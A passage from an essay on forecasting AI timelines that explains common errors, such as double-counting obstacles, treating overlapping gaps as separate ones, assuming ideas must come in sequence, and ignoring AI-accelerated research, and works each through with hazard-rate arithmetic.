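The easiest mistake is to count an obstacle twice. Someone might give a 50 per cent chance that a way of learning after deployment is missing, then also lengthen their estimate for the known work because models can't learn on the job. Applying a *q* of 0.5 to the November forecast for TED-AI would also count obstacles twice, because its authors had already considered everything they thought might delay TED-AI. Halstead makes a similar point about uplift. Any harm that AI's poor judgement does to coding today is already in the trend, so it needs a separate adjustment only if the harm will get worse.

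Overlapping obstacles cause the same problem. Suppose a forecaster lists learning after deployment, data efficiency and reliability, and gives each a 50 per cent chance of needing a new idea. The chance that none of them needs one is 12.5 per cent if the three are independent, but 50 per cent if one discovery would solve all three. Treating one gap as three would cut the five-year chance in the worked example from 57 per cent to at most 24 per cent.

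Another error is to assume that ideas must come one after another. If two ideas are missing and each has a hazard rate of 14 per cent, the chance of finding both within six years is 33 per cent when separate teams look for them from the start, and 21 per cent when the second search has to wait for the first. Known work, such as building data centres, robots and accounting connections, can often overlap with the search too. If only one year of work had to follow the idea, the five-year chance in the example would rise from 57 to 72 per cent.

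A constant hazard rate also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up the search. If AI systems doing research triple the rate after two years, the chance of finding the idea within six years rises from 57 to 86 per cent, and the chance of finishing within ten years rises from 79 to 93 per cent. METR's findings make some increase likely, but Epoch AI's models could barely improve on an existing training method, so a tripling within two years is far from certain. The lower rate is the safer guess if automating AI research itself requires the missing idea.
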